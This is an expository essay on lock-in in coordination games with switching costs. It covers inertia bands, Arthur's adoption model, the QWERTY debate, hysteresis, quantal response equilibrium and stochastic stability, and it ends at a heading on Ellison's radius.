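# Whether noisy learning can escape a locked-in equilibrium in coordination games with switching costs

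## The game, the switching cost and what static theory leaves out

In a coordination game, each player does best by doing what the others do, as when people choose which side of the road to drive on or which file format to use. Such games have several stable ways of playing, and one may be better for everybody than another. A population can still get stuck in the worse one because nobody gains by changing alone. Economists call this lock-in. *The Evolution of Coordination under Inertia* (Norman, 2003) mentions two possible cases, the QWERTY keyboard against the rival Dvorak layout and Microsoft's operating system against Linux.

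Lock-in seems even firmer when players face a switching cost, such as the effort of learning a new keyboard. Game theorists agree that the worse equilibrium can last, but they disagree about whether switching costs make lock-in firmer. The dispute is mostly about how long the worse equilibrium lasts, which is hard to work out.

### A pure coordination game

In each round of the game, 99 people choose between two actions, A and B, and each faces a random other member of the population. Two A-players who meet earn 3 each, two B-players earn 2 each, and players who choose different actions earn nothing. All 99 now play B, so each earns 2 a round, but each would earn 3 if everyone played A.

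What one player should do depends on what the rest are doing. A best reply is the action that earns the most given the others' actions. Suppose a share x of the population plays A. An A-player then earns 3 with probability x, so 3x on average, and a B-player earns 2(1 − x). A pays more when

3x > 2(1 − x), that is, when x > 2/5.

Forty per cent of 99 is 39.6, so the tipping point is 40 players. B has a slightly higher payoff when 39 people are on A (1.21 against 1.18), and A has a slightly higher payoff when 40 are (1.21 against 1.19).

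A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which everyone plays a best reply to everyone else. All-B is one, since a lone A-player would earn 0 instead of 2, and all-A is another, since a lone B-player would earn 0 instead of 3. Both are strict, meaning that each player has only one best reply. In the only other symmetric equilibrium, every player picks A with probability 0.4. Both actions then have an expected payoff of 1.2, but if a few extra players happen to pick A, it becomes the better choice for everyone.

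All-B is therefore a locked-in equilibrium, because no player gains by being the only one to leave it, even though all-A is payoff-dominant, meaning that it gives every player a higher payoff than any other equilibrium does.

In 1988, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a different way of ranking equilibria, called risk dominance. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action is best against an opponent equally likely to play either. *Switching Costs in Frequently Repeated Games* (Lipman and Wang, 2000) uses this as its definition. Against an opponent who plays each action half the time, A earns 1.5 on average and B earns 1, so all-A is risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant. Equivalently, all-A is risk-dominant when A's tipping point is below one half. Harsanyi and Selten's general version multiplies together what each player would lose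 by being the only one to leave an equilibrium, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. The product is 3 × 3 = 9 for all-A and 2 × 2 = 4 for all-B.

The two rankings always agree when every mismatch pays zero (economists call this a pure coordination game), so the better-paying equilibrium is also the less risky one. As Norman points out in the 2003 paper, caution about the other player's choice therefore can't explain why a population stays on the worse action in such a game. Norman suggests that the cost of switching keeps it there.

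### A stag hunt

Changing one payoff turns the game into a version of the stag hunt. A still earns 3 against A and 0 against B, but B now earns 2 whatever the other player does. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone.

All-A still gives each player 3 and all-B gives 2, so all-A is still payoff-dominant. But A is now better only when 3x > 2, so the tipping point is two thirds of the population. The two actions tie at exactly 66 A-players, and A is better from 67 onwards. Against an opponent equally likely to play A or B, A gives 1.5 and B gives 2, so B is risk-dominant.

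Norman's 2003 paper uses a more concrete stag hunt, about personal computers, from earlier work by Myatt and Wallace. Two Mac users earn 6 each and two IBM users earn 5 each. In a mixed pair, the Mac user gets only 2 and the IBM user gets 4, perhaps because IBM machines have wider outside support. Everyone would be better off on Macs, but buying one makes sense only if more than 60 per cent of the others have one. A population on IBM machines is therefore in the worse equilibrium, and no user gains by switching alone.

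To make A the best reply, 40 of the 99 must move in the pure coordination game and 67 in the stag hunt, a difference that matters a good deal for the effect of noise.

### Adding a cost of switching

Suppose next that a player pays a switching cost of δ = 0.6 every time they change action, in either direction.

Lipman and Wang give two reasons for taking switching costs seriously. Some of these costs are financial, such as the cost of setting up or shutting down a plant or printing new price lists. Others are mental, since a complicated action is hard to switch to even when switching costs no money. Norman (2006), in *Rapid Evolution under Inertia*, notes that in standard models, where switching is free, at least some players will switch for the tiniest gain. A population can therefore remain at a mix of the two actions only in the rare case where both have exactly equal payoffs. With a switching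 cost, remaining at a mix is no longer unusual.

To see where it happens, take the difference between what A pays and what B pays in the pure coordination game, which is 3x − 2(1 − x), or 5x − 2. A B-player moves to A only if this exceeds 0.6. An A-player moves to B only if it is below −0.6. Nobody moves when

−0.6 ≤ 5x − 2 ≤ 0.6, that is, when 0.28 ≤ x ≤ 0.52.

With 99 players the two edges come to 27.72 and 51.48, so the whole numbers in between run from 28 to 51. This range is the inertia band. Here is how play goes at and around its edges:

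| Players on A | A pays | B pays | With no cost | With δ = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 27 | 0.82 | 1.45 | everyone goes to B | everyone goes to B |
| 28 | 0.85 | 1.43 | everyone goes to B | nobody moves |
| 39 | 1.18 | 1.21 | everyone goes to B | nobody moves |
| 40 | 1.21 | 1.19 | everyone goes to A | nobody moves |
| 51 | 1.55 | 0.97 | everyone goes to A | nobody moves |
| 52 | 1.58 | 0.95 | everyone goes to A | everyone goes to A |

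The switching cost applies in both directions. When there are 40 or 45 A-players, it keeps B-players from switching to A, as they otherwise would. It also keeps A-players in place when there are only 30 of them and they would otherwise return to B.

The band is 2 × 99 × δ / 5 players wide, where 5 is the sum of what a player loses by mismatching in each equilibrium (3 and 2). Each extra 0.1 of switching cost adds about four states. At δ = 2 the lower edge reaches zero, and even a single A-player among 98 B-players would not switch back. For the same cost, the stag hunt has a wider band, from 47 to 85 A-players, because its payoff difference, 3x − 2, changes more slowly with x.

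These numbers rest on two assumptions. The first, which has little effect, is that each player treats the population's mix as the mix they face, ignoring their own weight in it. Norman's 2003 paper averages payoffs over the other 98 players only, which moves the lower edge from 28 to 29 and leaves the upper one at 51. The second assumption matters much more. Norman's players are myopic, so they compare the one-time switching cost with the gain from a single round. A player who expected the gain to last ten rounds would compare 0.6 with ten times that gain, and the band would shrink to just 39 and 40 A-players. Whether 0.6 is a large or a small cost therefore depends on how far ahead people look and how long a round is.

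### What equilibrium concepts leave open

The definition of Nash equilibrium does not refer to where play started. *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games* (Wolpert, Harré and colleagues, 2010) gives the usual definition, a set of equations in which each player's strategy maximises that player's expected payoff given everyone else's, and notes that the equations generally have several solutions. The inputs are the players, their actions and their payoffs. These are the same for a population that has played B for fifty years and one that has never played before, so both have the same equilibria. The definition also leaves out time, so all-B is an equilibrium whether it would last a week or a century.

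Refinements of Nash equilibrium, stricter tests meant to rule out implausible equilibria, don't help much. Requiring a strict equilibrium rules out the one in which everyone randomises but keeps both all-A and all-B. Evolutionary stability, a test from biology that requires a small group of deviants to do worse than the incumbents, gives the same result. Norman (2003) concludes that there is "no apparent way of selecting between them".

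Payoff dominance and risk dominance do select an equilibrium. In the pure coordination game both pick all-A, and in the stag hunt payoff dominance picks all-A while risk dominance picks all-B. But the 99 players in the pure coordination game are on all-B, and neither criterion gives a date by which they should reach all-A. Their staying on all-B therefore can't show whether the prediction is false or just hasn't come true yet.

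Adding the switching cost makes the static prediction less precise. Without it, the myopic population has two rest points in the pure coordination game. With δ = 0.6 it has 26, made up of the two extremes and the 24 states of the inertia band. In the stag hunt it has 41.

Lipman and Wang get a definite prediction from a coordination game with switching costs. Two fully rational players play over a fixed length of time divided into many short periods, and each change of action has a small cost. Near the end, neither player switches, because too little time remains to recover the cost. Now suppose that, slightly earlier, one player is on A and the other on B. With the payoffs of the pure coordination game, the B-player would gain 3 per unit of time by switching, while the A-player would gain only 2. So there is a stretch of time in which switching is worthwhile for the B-player but not for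 the A-player. The A-player can therefore stay on A, and the B-player switches. This makes A safe to play slightly earlier as well, and the same reasoning extends back to the first period, where both players choose A.

They prove that playing the payoff-dominant equilibrium throughout is the only subgame perfect outcome (the only one that rests on no threat or promise a player would later refuse to carry out) when that equilibrium is also risk-dominant, the switching cost is small and the periods are short enough relative to the cost. In the stag hunt, by contrast, the A-player in a mismatched pair gains 2 by switching and the B-player gains only 1, so B is the action a player can commit to, and both all-A and all-B are subgame perfect outcomes.

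This result is striking because the same game without switching costs has a great many equilibria when two players repeat it. But it doesn't settle the case of the 99, because Lipman and Wang's two players choose their first action with no switching cost. Under the theorem, they would start on A and never leave. The theorem doesn't cover how long a myopic population that already plays B would take to leave it.

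### Adding time

An adjustment process, which is a rule for how play in one round leads to play in the next, supplies what static theory leaves out. It has a starting point (here, zero A-players), a path (the number of A-players in each later round) and a speed. The speed depends on details that equilibrium concepts don't include. For example, if the pure coordination game starts at 52 A-players with δ = 0.6 and everyone reconsiders in every round, the remaining 47 players switch at once. If one random player reconsiders per round, the switch takes about 440 rounds on average, because as more players move to A, most of those who get a turn are already there.

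A population that starts at all-B stays there unless something disturbs it, because every player is already playing a best reply. Models that address lock-in therefore add noise, so that players usually choose the best reply to current play but sometimes choose something else. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) studies a finite population in which successful actions spread and players can change action at random in every period. Norman extends this model with a switching cost. Stochastic stability describes where the population spends its time in the long run as errors become very rare. The escape time is the expected time until a population that starts in one equilibrium reaches the other. Both depend on what the errors are like, for instance on whether all errors are equally likely or, as under the logit rule, errors that lose more payoff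 are rarer.

A process with a starting point also allows for hysteresis, in which present play depends on past conditions, so reversing a change in conditions does not reverse its effect. According to *Hysteresis* (Isaac, 1992), the nineteenth-century physicist James Alfred Ewing coined the word for the way iron and similar metals stay altered after temporary exposure to a magnetic field.

In the pure coordination game, hysteresis occurs even without a switching cost, but the cost widens the range over which it occurs. Suppose a government pays every A-player a subsidy. Starting from all-B, a player who moves to A gives up 2 and receives the subsidy, so with δ = 0.6 nobody moves until the subsidy exceeds 2.6, and then everybody does. If the government then removes the subsidy, the A-players stay, because they earn 3 from each other and would earn 0 by going back. To drive them back to B,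 the government would have to tax A by more than 3.6. Between a tax of 3.6 and a subsidy of 2.6, the population can be at all-A or all-B, depending on its past. With no switching cost, this range runs from a tax of 3 to a subsidy of 2.

Wolpert and colleagues found the same thing in two-player games with no switching cost. Their players reply noisily, and a tax that shrinks the stakes makes the replies noisier. Raising taxes gradually and then removing them could move the players from a poor equilibrium to one that was better for both. In *The effect of hysteresis on equilibrium selection in coordination games*, Romero (2015) derived conditions for hysteresis in a related game, where a group's earnings depend on its least hard-working member, and confirmed in the laboratory that play depends heavily on what the group did before.

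Without a subsidy or tax, the population of 99 can leave B only through its own errors. The inertia band gives one reason to expect the switching cost to slow this escape and another to expect it to speed it up. Without the cost, A takes over once 40 players are on it. With the cost, A needs 52 players, which should make escape slower. But without the cost, any group of up to 39 A-players returns to B before the next errors can add to it, while with the cost a group of 28 stays on A and can grow.

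## The view that history decides

Many economists who study technical standards think that a locked-in population usually stays where it is. On this view, the 99 players play B because they started on B, and their occasional mistakes are too few and too scattered to move the population off B. The best-known argument for this view comes from a model of how new technologies spread.

### Arthur's model of adoption

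The economist Brian Arthur set out a first version of the model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) and published the model in 1989. Page reports in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In* that the 1989 paper has more than 13,000 citations.

Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one, so neither is established at the start. Buyers arrive one at a time, when their old equipment wears out, so they can't wait. Each buys A or B and keeps it for good. R-buyers, who naturally prefer A, and S-buyers, who naturally prefer B, are equally common. But each technology also becomes more attractive as more people buy it, which economists call increasing returns. This could happen because experience improves the design, or because users benefit from each other, as railways do when connecting lines share a track gauge (an example from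 the survey *Path Dependence*).

Suppose that, when sales are equal, an R-buyer values A at 0.95 more than B and an S-buyer values B at 0.45 more than A. Each earlier purchase of a technology adds 0.1 to its value for everyone. An S-buyer chooses A once A is 5 purchases ahead, because its lead is then worth 0.5, more than the 0.45 preference for B. An R-buyer chooses B once B is 10 ahead. In general, buyers who naturally prefer one technology choose the other once its lead exceeds the size of their preference divided by the value that each purchase adds for them.

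Until one of these leads occurs, every buyer follows their own taste, so d goes up or down by one with equal chance. Eventually it reaches +5 or −10, which takes 50 purchases on average. From then on, both types buy the same technology, and its lead grows with every purchase. A wins two times out of three (10/15). A technology can win even if most buyers naturally prefer the other one. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a web appendix, gives the formula for unequal types. Under this formula, A still wins about 13 per cent of the time when 60 per cent of buyers are S-buyers.

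With increasing returns, a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it, and the order in which buyers arrive decides which technology wins. Someone who knew every buyer's preferences but not that order could not predict the winner. If popularity made a technology less attractive, buyers would keep moving to whichever one was behind, and the market would split evenly whatever the order of arrival.

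The winner can also be the worse technology. In an example from the 1989 paper, all buyers have the same preferences, and the first would get 10 from A or 4 from B. B's payoff grows faster with adoption and is higher than A's once more than 30 people have adopted it. But the first buyer chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the next buyer, and so nobody adopts B.

A small subsidy can't reverse the result either. In the example with two types, A's lead has grown to 105 by 100 purchases after it wins, and even an S-buyer would then need a subsidy of more than 10 to choose B. Arthur adds that a subsidy large enough to bring back the losing technology would drive out the winning one, so a government that wants both to survive would find it hard to set the right amount.

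Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, object that the buyers know implausibly little. If everyone knew the payoffs and the number of buyers to come, they could all choose B from the start. If a buyer's payoff depends only on earlier purchases, everyone would rather buy last, and Arthur rules out waiting only by assuming that old equipment fails at a fixed time. They also argue that whoever owns the better technology could profit by paying people to adopt it early. These objections are about foresight, which the myopic players in the game of 99 don't have.

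How Arthur's model would respond to noise matters more for that game. His buyers make no mistakes, so all the randomness comes from their order of arrival. Suppose instead that each buyer picks the worse technology 5 per cent of the time. Once A is 5 ahead, its lead grows with probability 0.95 and shrinks with probability 0.05, and the chance that it ever falls back to 4 is 0.05/0.95, or one in 19. Once A is 15 ahead, the chance that its lead ever falls back to 4 is less than one in 100 trillion. Mistakes at this rate may delay lock-in but can't prevent it.

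This happens because the market grows forever and every purchase is permanent, so the lead that mistakes would have to undo keeps getting bigger. In a fixed population whose members reconsider, B's lead can never exceed 99, and enough mistakes close together can always undo it. Arthur noted that his result weakens if increasing returns run out, in which case both technologies can survive. So his model strongly supports the view that history decides which standard a growing market adopts, but gives much weaker support to the view that a fixed population never leaves the standard it has.

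### The QWERTY dispute

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) gave economists their favourite example of lock-in. In the late 1860s and early 1870s Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys of his typewriter so that the metal bars carrying the letters would jam less often. The arms maker Remington took over production in 1873. David estimates that the United States had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. By then other designs had solved the jamming problem differently. One rival keyboard had the letters DHIATENSOR in its home row, where typists rest their fingers, and those ten letters can spell more than 70 per cent of English words.

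David thinks QWERTY won because touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s, used Remington's keyboard from the start. Offices then bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, and typists learned the layout because offices had the machines. Retraining typists was expensive, while changing the keys on a new machine was becoming cheap, so the main makers of other keyboards began to offer QWERTY between 1895 and 1905. In David's view the industry had standardised on "the wrong system".

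The evidence that it was wrong came mostly from the keyboard that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in the 1930s. David reports that in US Navy experiments in the 1940s, the extra speed covered the cost of retraining a typist within ten days of full-time work. According to the Library of Congress (2023), the Navy reported a production gain of about 74 per cent. But Dvorak was by then a Navy commander whose job was to find ways to speed up the Navy's production, so the test was hardly neutral.

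Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reviewed the typing experiments, the ergonomic studies and the early competition between keyboards. They found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior to Dvorak's layout and concluded that it was about as good as any alternative. A 1956 government test supports them. Earle Strong retrained a group of QWERTY typists on the Dvorak keyboard for the General Services Administration, which buys equipment for the US government. According to the encyclopedia-style article *Dvorak keyboard layout*, they needed 100 hours to regain their old speed. Strong then gave a matched group extra QWERTY training while the first group continued on Dvorak. He found no advantage for Dvorak, and the government kept QWERTY.

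Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, points out that three studies cited by Liebowitz and Margolis found Dvorak typists to be 2.3, 5 and 6.2 per cent faster. Kay argues that a rival with even this small an advantage should normally win unless something blocks it. But the time needed to retrain could fully explain why Dvorak has not won. A typist who loses 100 hours to retraining and then types 5 per cent faster needs about 2,000 hours of typing, or a year of full-time work, to make up the loss. Many typists would reasonably stay with QWERTY even if everyone else had already switched.

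Later work has also changed the story of QWERTY's origin. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Galbraith and Kay (2025) use about 600 letters, patents and other documents from Sholes's circle to argue that he designed the layout so that letters on neighbouring typebars rarely follow each other in English. In a Mark Twain book of 145,000 words, such letters follow each other 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout. QWERTY was therefore close to the best available design for the machines of the 1870s, and Galbraith and Kay want economists to stop using it as the standard example of an inferior design that won by accident. In 2011 Kay had drawn nearly the opposite lesson from similar evidence, that the layout was an excellent solution to a temporary problem and outlasted the problem. These readings are compatible, because a layout can be well chosen and still be hard to abandon later.

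The dispute is now mostly about whether people could have done better with what they knew at the time. Liebowitz and Margolis think lock-in challenges standard economics only if somebody knew of a better outcome and could feasibly have brought it about. Andreas Reinstaller and Werner Hölzl defended David in 2009, but Langlois (2009), in *QWERTY in the Long Run*, judges that their defence fails, mostly because they misread Liebowitz and Margolis. Klein (2009), in *More Evidence Against the QWERTY Effect*, quotes a laboratory study of platform competition in which subjects never got stuck on the inferior platform in sixty runs, even when it had a big head start. That is evidence against markets easily locking in to bad standards, but we can infer little from it about keyboards, where people have to retrain.

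The QWERTY case is also a poor test of coordination, because it mixes the need for others to change with each person's own reasons not to. David mentions that the Apple IIc had a built-in switch that changed its keyboard to Dvorak. Someone who types only on their own computer doesn't need other people to change, yet most people still use QWERTY. For people like this, at least, the obstacle is the effort of relearning or the small size of the gain.

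### Two sources of hysteresis

Farrell and Klemperer (2007), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, distinguish switching costs from network effects. Switching costs arise when buyers want new purchases to be compatible with their own earlier ones, and network effects arise when buyers want to be compatible with other people. Either can tie people to past choices, though Farrell and Klemperer add that lock-in is "seldom absolute".

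A switching cost can cause hysteresis even for someone who doesn't care what anyone else does. The standard example is Avinash Dixit's 1989 model of a firm that decides when to enter and leave a market. Suppose running the business costs 1 a year, entering costs 4, leaving is free and the interest rate is 2.5 per cent. If the firm expected today's price to last forever, it would enter when the price was above 1.10, which covers the running cost and the interest on the entry cost. Once in, it would stay until the price fell below 1. Between 1 and 1.10, whether the firm is in the market depends on whether it was there before.

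Dixit's firm knows that the price will change at random, and this makes the gap much wider. If the price typically moves by 10 per cent a year with no trend, the firm enters only above about 1.47 and leaves only below about 0.77. A firm outside the market waits because the price could fall just after it pays to enter. A firm inside accepts losses because, if it left and the price recovered, it would have to pay 4 again. Romero mentions that Dixit also applied the idea to Japanese firms in the United States, which might stay after the exchange rate that attracted them had changed.

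The myopic players in the coordination game ignore the value of waiting, so their switching cost adds a gap of δ on each side. In the pure coordination game, which has no switching cost, play follows a loop as a subsidy on A rises and then falls until it becomes a tax. The loop runs from a tax of 3 to a subsidy of 2, and this range of 5 comes entirely from coordination.

To isolate the effect of the switching cost, suppose that half of the other players are on A and half on B, and that they stay there whatever one player does. That player's payoff is then 1.5 from A and 1 from B. With δ = 0.6, the player moves to A when a subsidy on A exceeds 0.1 and returns to B when a tax on A exceeds 1.1. Between these two thresholds, a range of 1.2, the player doesn't switch.

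| What holds players in place | B gives way at a subsidy of | A gives way at a tax of | Width of the range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switching cost of 0.6 only | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Coordination only | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Both | 2.6 | 3.6 | 6.2 |

The two ranges add exactly, so in any pure coordination game with myopic players the combined range is the sum of the two matching payoffs plus 2δ. The stag hunt has a coordination range of only 3, from a tax of 1 to a subsidy of 2, and the same switching cost adds 1.2.

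The extra width can determine whether a policy works. Suppose the government raises the subsidy to 2.3 and then withdraws it. If players have no switching cost, they all move to A as the subsidy rises and stay there after it ends. If their switching cost is 0.6, they never leave B and the policy fails.

### Noise inside a static equilibrium

Nobody in this loop makes mistakes. Quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, adds mistakes without adding time. Players follow the logit rule, and the higher their precision, β, the fewer mistakes they make. The players' choice probabilities are in equilibrium when each player's probabilities are the logit reply to everyone else's. In the pure coordination game with a subsidy s, the share x on A must satisfy

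x = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(5x − 2 + s))).

With β = 2 and no subsidy, this equation has three solutions, at about 0.02, 0.33 and 0.997. They are noisy versions of the equilibria in which everyone plays B, everyone randomises and everyone plays A, respectively.

Solving the equation for the subsidy shows how the solutions fit together:

s = 2 − 5x + ln(x/(1 − x))/β.

When β is above 4/5, the subsidy that supports x rises, then falls, then rises again as x goes from 0 to 1. On a graph with the subsidy along the bottom and x up the side, the curve is S-shaped. The threshold is 4/5 because the subsidy falls only where 5 is greater than 1/(βx(1 − x)), and x(1 − x) is never more than 1/4. Below that threshold, each subsidy has a single solution, so there's no loop.

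With β = 2 the curve turns at a subsidy of about 0.40 and at a tax of about 1.40, so history can matter over a range 1.8 wide, compared with 5 when nobody makes mistakes. If β is below about 1.38, the solution near all-B disappears even without a subsidy. At that precision, a player surrounded by B-players tries A about 6 per cent of the time. This makes A slightly more attractive to everyone else, so they try it more often, and the feedback is just strong enough to carry the population to A. Even in a static concept, then, history can decide the outcome only if players are fairly precise.

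Romero found a similar condition for the minimum-effort game. Each of N players chooses high effort H or low effort L, and earns the lowest effort in the group minus c times their own effort. If everyone chooses high effort with probability σ, a player gains from high effort only if all the others choose it too, which has probability σ^(N−1). The equilibrium condition is

σ = 1 / (1 + e^(β(H − L)(c − σ^(N−1)))).

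Romero proves that, as the cost c varies, the solutions form an S-shaped curve when

β > (N/(N − 1))^N / (H − L).

The numerator is 4 for two players and 3.16 for four, and it approaches 2.72 in very large groups. The critical precision falls because, in a larger group, the chance that all the others work hard changes more steeply with σ when σ is high. Hysteresis is therefore possible over a wider range of precision in larger groups, provided that players' precision does not depend on group size.

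But the condition guarantees a loop only at some costs. With Romero's efforts of 6 and 1.5 and groups of four, the critical precision is 0.70. For the loop to include a cost of 0.5, where his groups played very differently depending on whether the cost had been rising or falling, β must be at least about 1.8.

An S-shaped curve also isn't enough to produce hysteresis. For a cost in the middle of the curve, the equation has three solutions and gives no reason to expect one over another. Romero therefore assumes that, as the cost changes gradually, players stay on their current part of the curve for as long as it exists. This assumption brings history into the model. It is plausible, since people usually expect others to do roughly what they did last time, and Romero's laboratory results fit it.

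Whether this view stays plausible over a long time is a separate question. In the pure coordination game with β = 2, about 2 of the 99 players are on A in the solution near all-B, and A takes over only if about 33 are. If each player chooses independently, the number on A varies from round to round with a standard deviation of about 1.5, so 33 is about twenty standard deviations above the average. This is a good reason to expect players to stay on their branch for any ordinary length of time. But the probability of leaving it isn't zero, and an equilibrium concept that uses only average shares leaves out these fluctuations.

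### A 2026 model with a status-quo bias

*Strategic Inertia and Institutional Change* (Eshaghi Gordji, Berahman and Eshaghi, May 2026) adds a switching cost to quantal response equilibrium to compare a tax on the established action with a ban on it. Two players each choose A or B, and B is the default. In the paper's example, each player earns 6 if both choose B and 7 if both choose A. If they choose differently, the player who chose A earns 2 and the other earns 1. Choosing A also costs δ = 1.5.

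They prove that there is only one equilibrium if β times the sum of the two mismatch losses (7 − 1 = 6 and 6 − 2 = 4) is less than 4, the same number as in Romero's condition for two players. They then assume that this condition holds, in which case a tax of 0.5 on B makes the two actions equally likely, whatever the precision. But the assumption rules out hysteresis, because play can't depend on the past if there is only one equilibrium at every tax. It also rules out lock-in, because β must be below 0.4 with these payoffs, and at β = 0.3 players choose B only about 64 per cent of the time.

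The numerical example breaks the assumption, because it sets β to 1, which makes the product 10. The probability p of choosing B must then satisfy

p = 1 / (1 + e^(4.5 − 10p)).

Eshaghi Gordji and colleagues report a unique solution of 0.78. Substituting 0.78 into the right-hand side of the equation gives 0.964, so it isn't a solution. The equation has three solutions, near 0.012, 0.416 and 0.996. Even with no tax, then, almost all players could be on A or almost all on B, depending on where they started.

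This undermines the tax threshold. At a tax of 0.5, choosing each action half the time is a solution, but an unstable one. There are two others, in which players choose A with probability near 0.007 or 0.993. The solution near all-B disappears only at a tax of about 2.3. If players stay on their branch, that is the tax needed to move them from B, and it does depend on precision. Players who never made mistakes would leave B only if the tax exceeded 5.5.

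The reported welfare figures are also wrong. At p = 0.78 their formula gives an average payoff of 4.50, not 6.34. Their main conclusion still holds, because everyone earns 7 under a ban and less under any tax, but the difference is tiny once the tax is high enough to move players off B. At a tax of 3, players choose B less than one time in a thousand.

The model also treats the switching cost in an unusual way. B stays the default, so players pay δ whenever they choose A, even if they have been choosing it for years. The cost therefore works like a permanent tax on A, which moves the whole loop by 1.5 without widening it. If players paid only when they changed action, the cost would widen a loop of error-free play by 3.

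Eshaghi Gordji and colleagues describe hysteresis as "absent from the static QRE" (quantal response equilibrium). That is true in the sense that QRE does not include time, but their own example has the S-shaped curve that hysteresis needs. They suggest adding noisy best replies over time in future work to show how fast a population changes. Game theorists have studied such models since the early 1990s, and in many of them history does not determine the long-run outcome.

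## The view that noise settles the matter in the long run

Dean Foster and Peyton Young published the first of these models in 1990. Kandori, Mailath and Rob published another in 1993, as did Young alone. In all three models, if people keep making occasional mistakes, the population's starting point doesn't matter in the long run. The 99 players stuck on B in the pure coordination game will eventually leave it and from then on spend almost all of their time on A.

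In Norman's version, which is easy to work with, all 99 players reconsider at once in each period. Each player chooses the best reply to the previous period's mix of actions with probability 1 − ε and picks an action at random with probability ε. These mistakes are uniform, because ε is the same however much a player loses by choosing wrongly. On average, half of the random picks are right, so at ε = 0.1 a player chooses the wrong action 5 per cent of the time. The players in Young's 1993 model know less, since each sees only a sample of recent play. None of the calculations below includes a switching cost.

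### Why the starting point stops mattering

If nobody ever erred, a population on all-B would stay there forever. But if everyone has some chance of erring in every period, there is some chance, however small, that any given set of players errs at the same time, so the population can move from any mix of actions to any other in a single period. Young (1996), in *Social Coordination and Social Change*, combines this fact with a standard theorem about random processes whose next step depends only on their present state. If such a process has finitely many states and can get from each one to every other, the share of time it spends in each state settles down to a fixed number that doesn't depend on where the process began.

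If two populations of 99 start at all-A and all-B and make mistakes independently of each other, they will eventually have the same number of A-players in the same period. From then on they face the same odds, so their futures don't depend on where they started. This argument only works for a population of fixed size, so it doesn't apply to Arthur's growing market.

In a group of nine players with the payoffs of the pure coordination game, A is the better choice if at least four players chose it in the last period. The group therefore leaves B when four or more players choose A by mistake in the same period, and leaves A when six or more choose B by mistake.

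| Chance that a player picks at random (ε) | Average stay on B | Average stay on A | Share of time on B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 120 periods | 15,600 periods | 0.77% |
| 10% | 1,556 periods | 869,000 periods | 0.18% |
| 2% | 826,000 periods | 12 billion periods | 0.007% |

The group never settles permanently, because after a very long time on A it returns to B for a while. But as the mistake rate ε falls towards zero, the stays on A lengthen much faster than the stays on B, so B's share of the time also shrinks towards zero. A state is stochastically stable if its share of the time does not shrink to zero as ε does. Here, only all-A is stochastically stable.

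### Counting mistakes

One can find the stochastically stable state without calculating those shares. The probability that k particular players all make mistakes in the same period is proportional to ε^k, so when ε is tiny, players spend almost all of their time in the equilibrium that takes more simultaneous mistakes to leave.

In the population of 99, with its tipping point of 40 players, it takes 40 mistakes to leave all-B. It takes 60 to leave all-A, because B is the better choice only when 39 or fewer players are still on A. The time spent on B, as a fraction of the time spent on A, is roughly

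(2/3) × (ε/2)^20.

The exponent is 20, the difference between 60 and 40. The factor of 2/3 appears because there are only two-thirds as many ways to choose 60 players out of 99 as to choose 40. At ε = 0.1, the players spend about 2 parts in 10^26 of their time at B.

In any symmetric game with two actions and two strict equilibria, this method selects the risk-dominant equilibrium, apart from rounding effects in small groups. A tipping point below one half makes all-A both risk-dominant and harder to leave than the other equilibrium. The selection of the risk-dominant equilibrium is the best-known result of the 1993 models.

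The method also works for games with more actions, such as the example of married couples and property in Young's 1996 paper. Each spouse proposes that the husband own everything, that the wife own everything, or that they own everything jointly. If their proposals match, a sole owner gets 5, a spouse who owns nothing gets 1, and joint owners get 3 each. If the proposals differ, both get nothing.

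Suppose the norm is that husbands own everything. If more than a quarter of men propose joint ownership by mistake, women do better to propose it too. At exactly a quarter, both proposals give women an average of 0.75, from either a one-in-four chance of 3 or a three-in-four chance of 1. Once women switch, men do better to switch too. But if joint ownership is the norm, more than three eighths of women must mistakenly offer the husband everything before men do better by asking for it. Joint ownership is stochastically stable because it is easier to reach than to leave.

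Young proves more generally that the stable conventions in pure coordination games are always efficient, meaning that no other convention would give everyone a higher payoff. These conventions also tend not to leave any group very badly off.

### When noise keeps the worse equilibrium

In the stag hunt, the two actions tie at 66 A-players. If tied players toss a coin, 66 mistakes can be enough to leave all-B, and 33 are enough to leave all-A. All-B is therefore stochastically stable, although all-A is payoff-dominant. At ε = 0.1, a population that reached all-A would stay there for about 10^18 periods, and one on all-B would stay for about 10^62.

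Norman's example of the Mac and IBM users is similar. It takes 60 mistaken purchases to dislodge IBM and only 40 to dislodge the Mac, so in the long run nearly everyone uses IBM, which has the lower payoff. Noise moves a locked-in population to the better equilibrium for good only if that equilibrium is also risk-dominant. Otherwise, noise would eventually bring the population back to the worse one.

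This result depends on how the population moves. In the 1993 models it leaves an equilibrium in one jump, so what matters is how many players have to move, regardless of how much they lose by moving. *Muddling Through* (Binmore and Samuelson, 1994) studies players who change one at a time and abandon an action when its payoff disappoints them. Such a population has to pass through all the states in between, against the pull of the equilibrium it is leaving, so the strength of that pull matters too. In some games the population ends up at the payoff-dominant equilibrium even though it is not risk-dominant.

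### Ellison's radius and coradius

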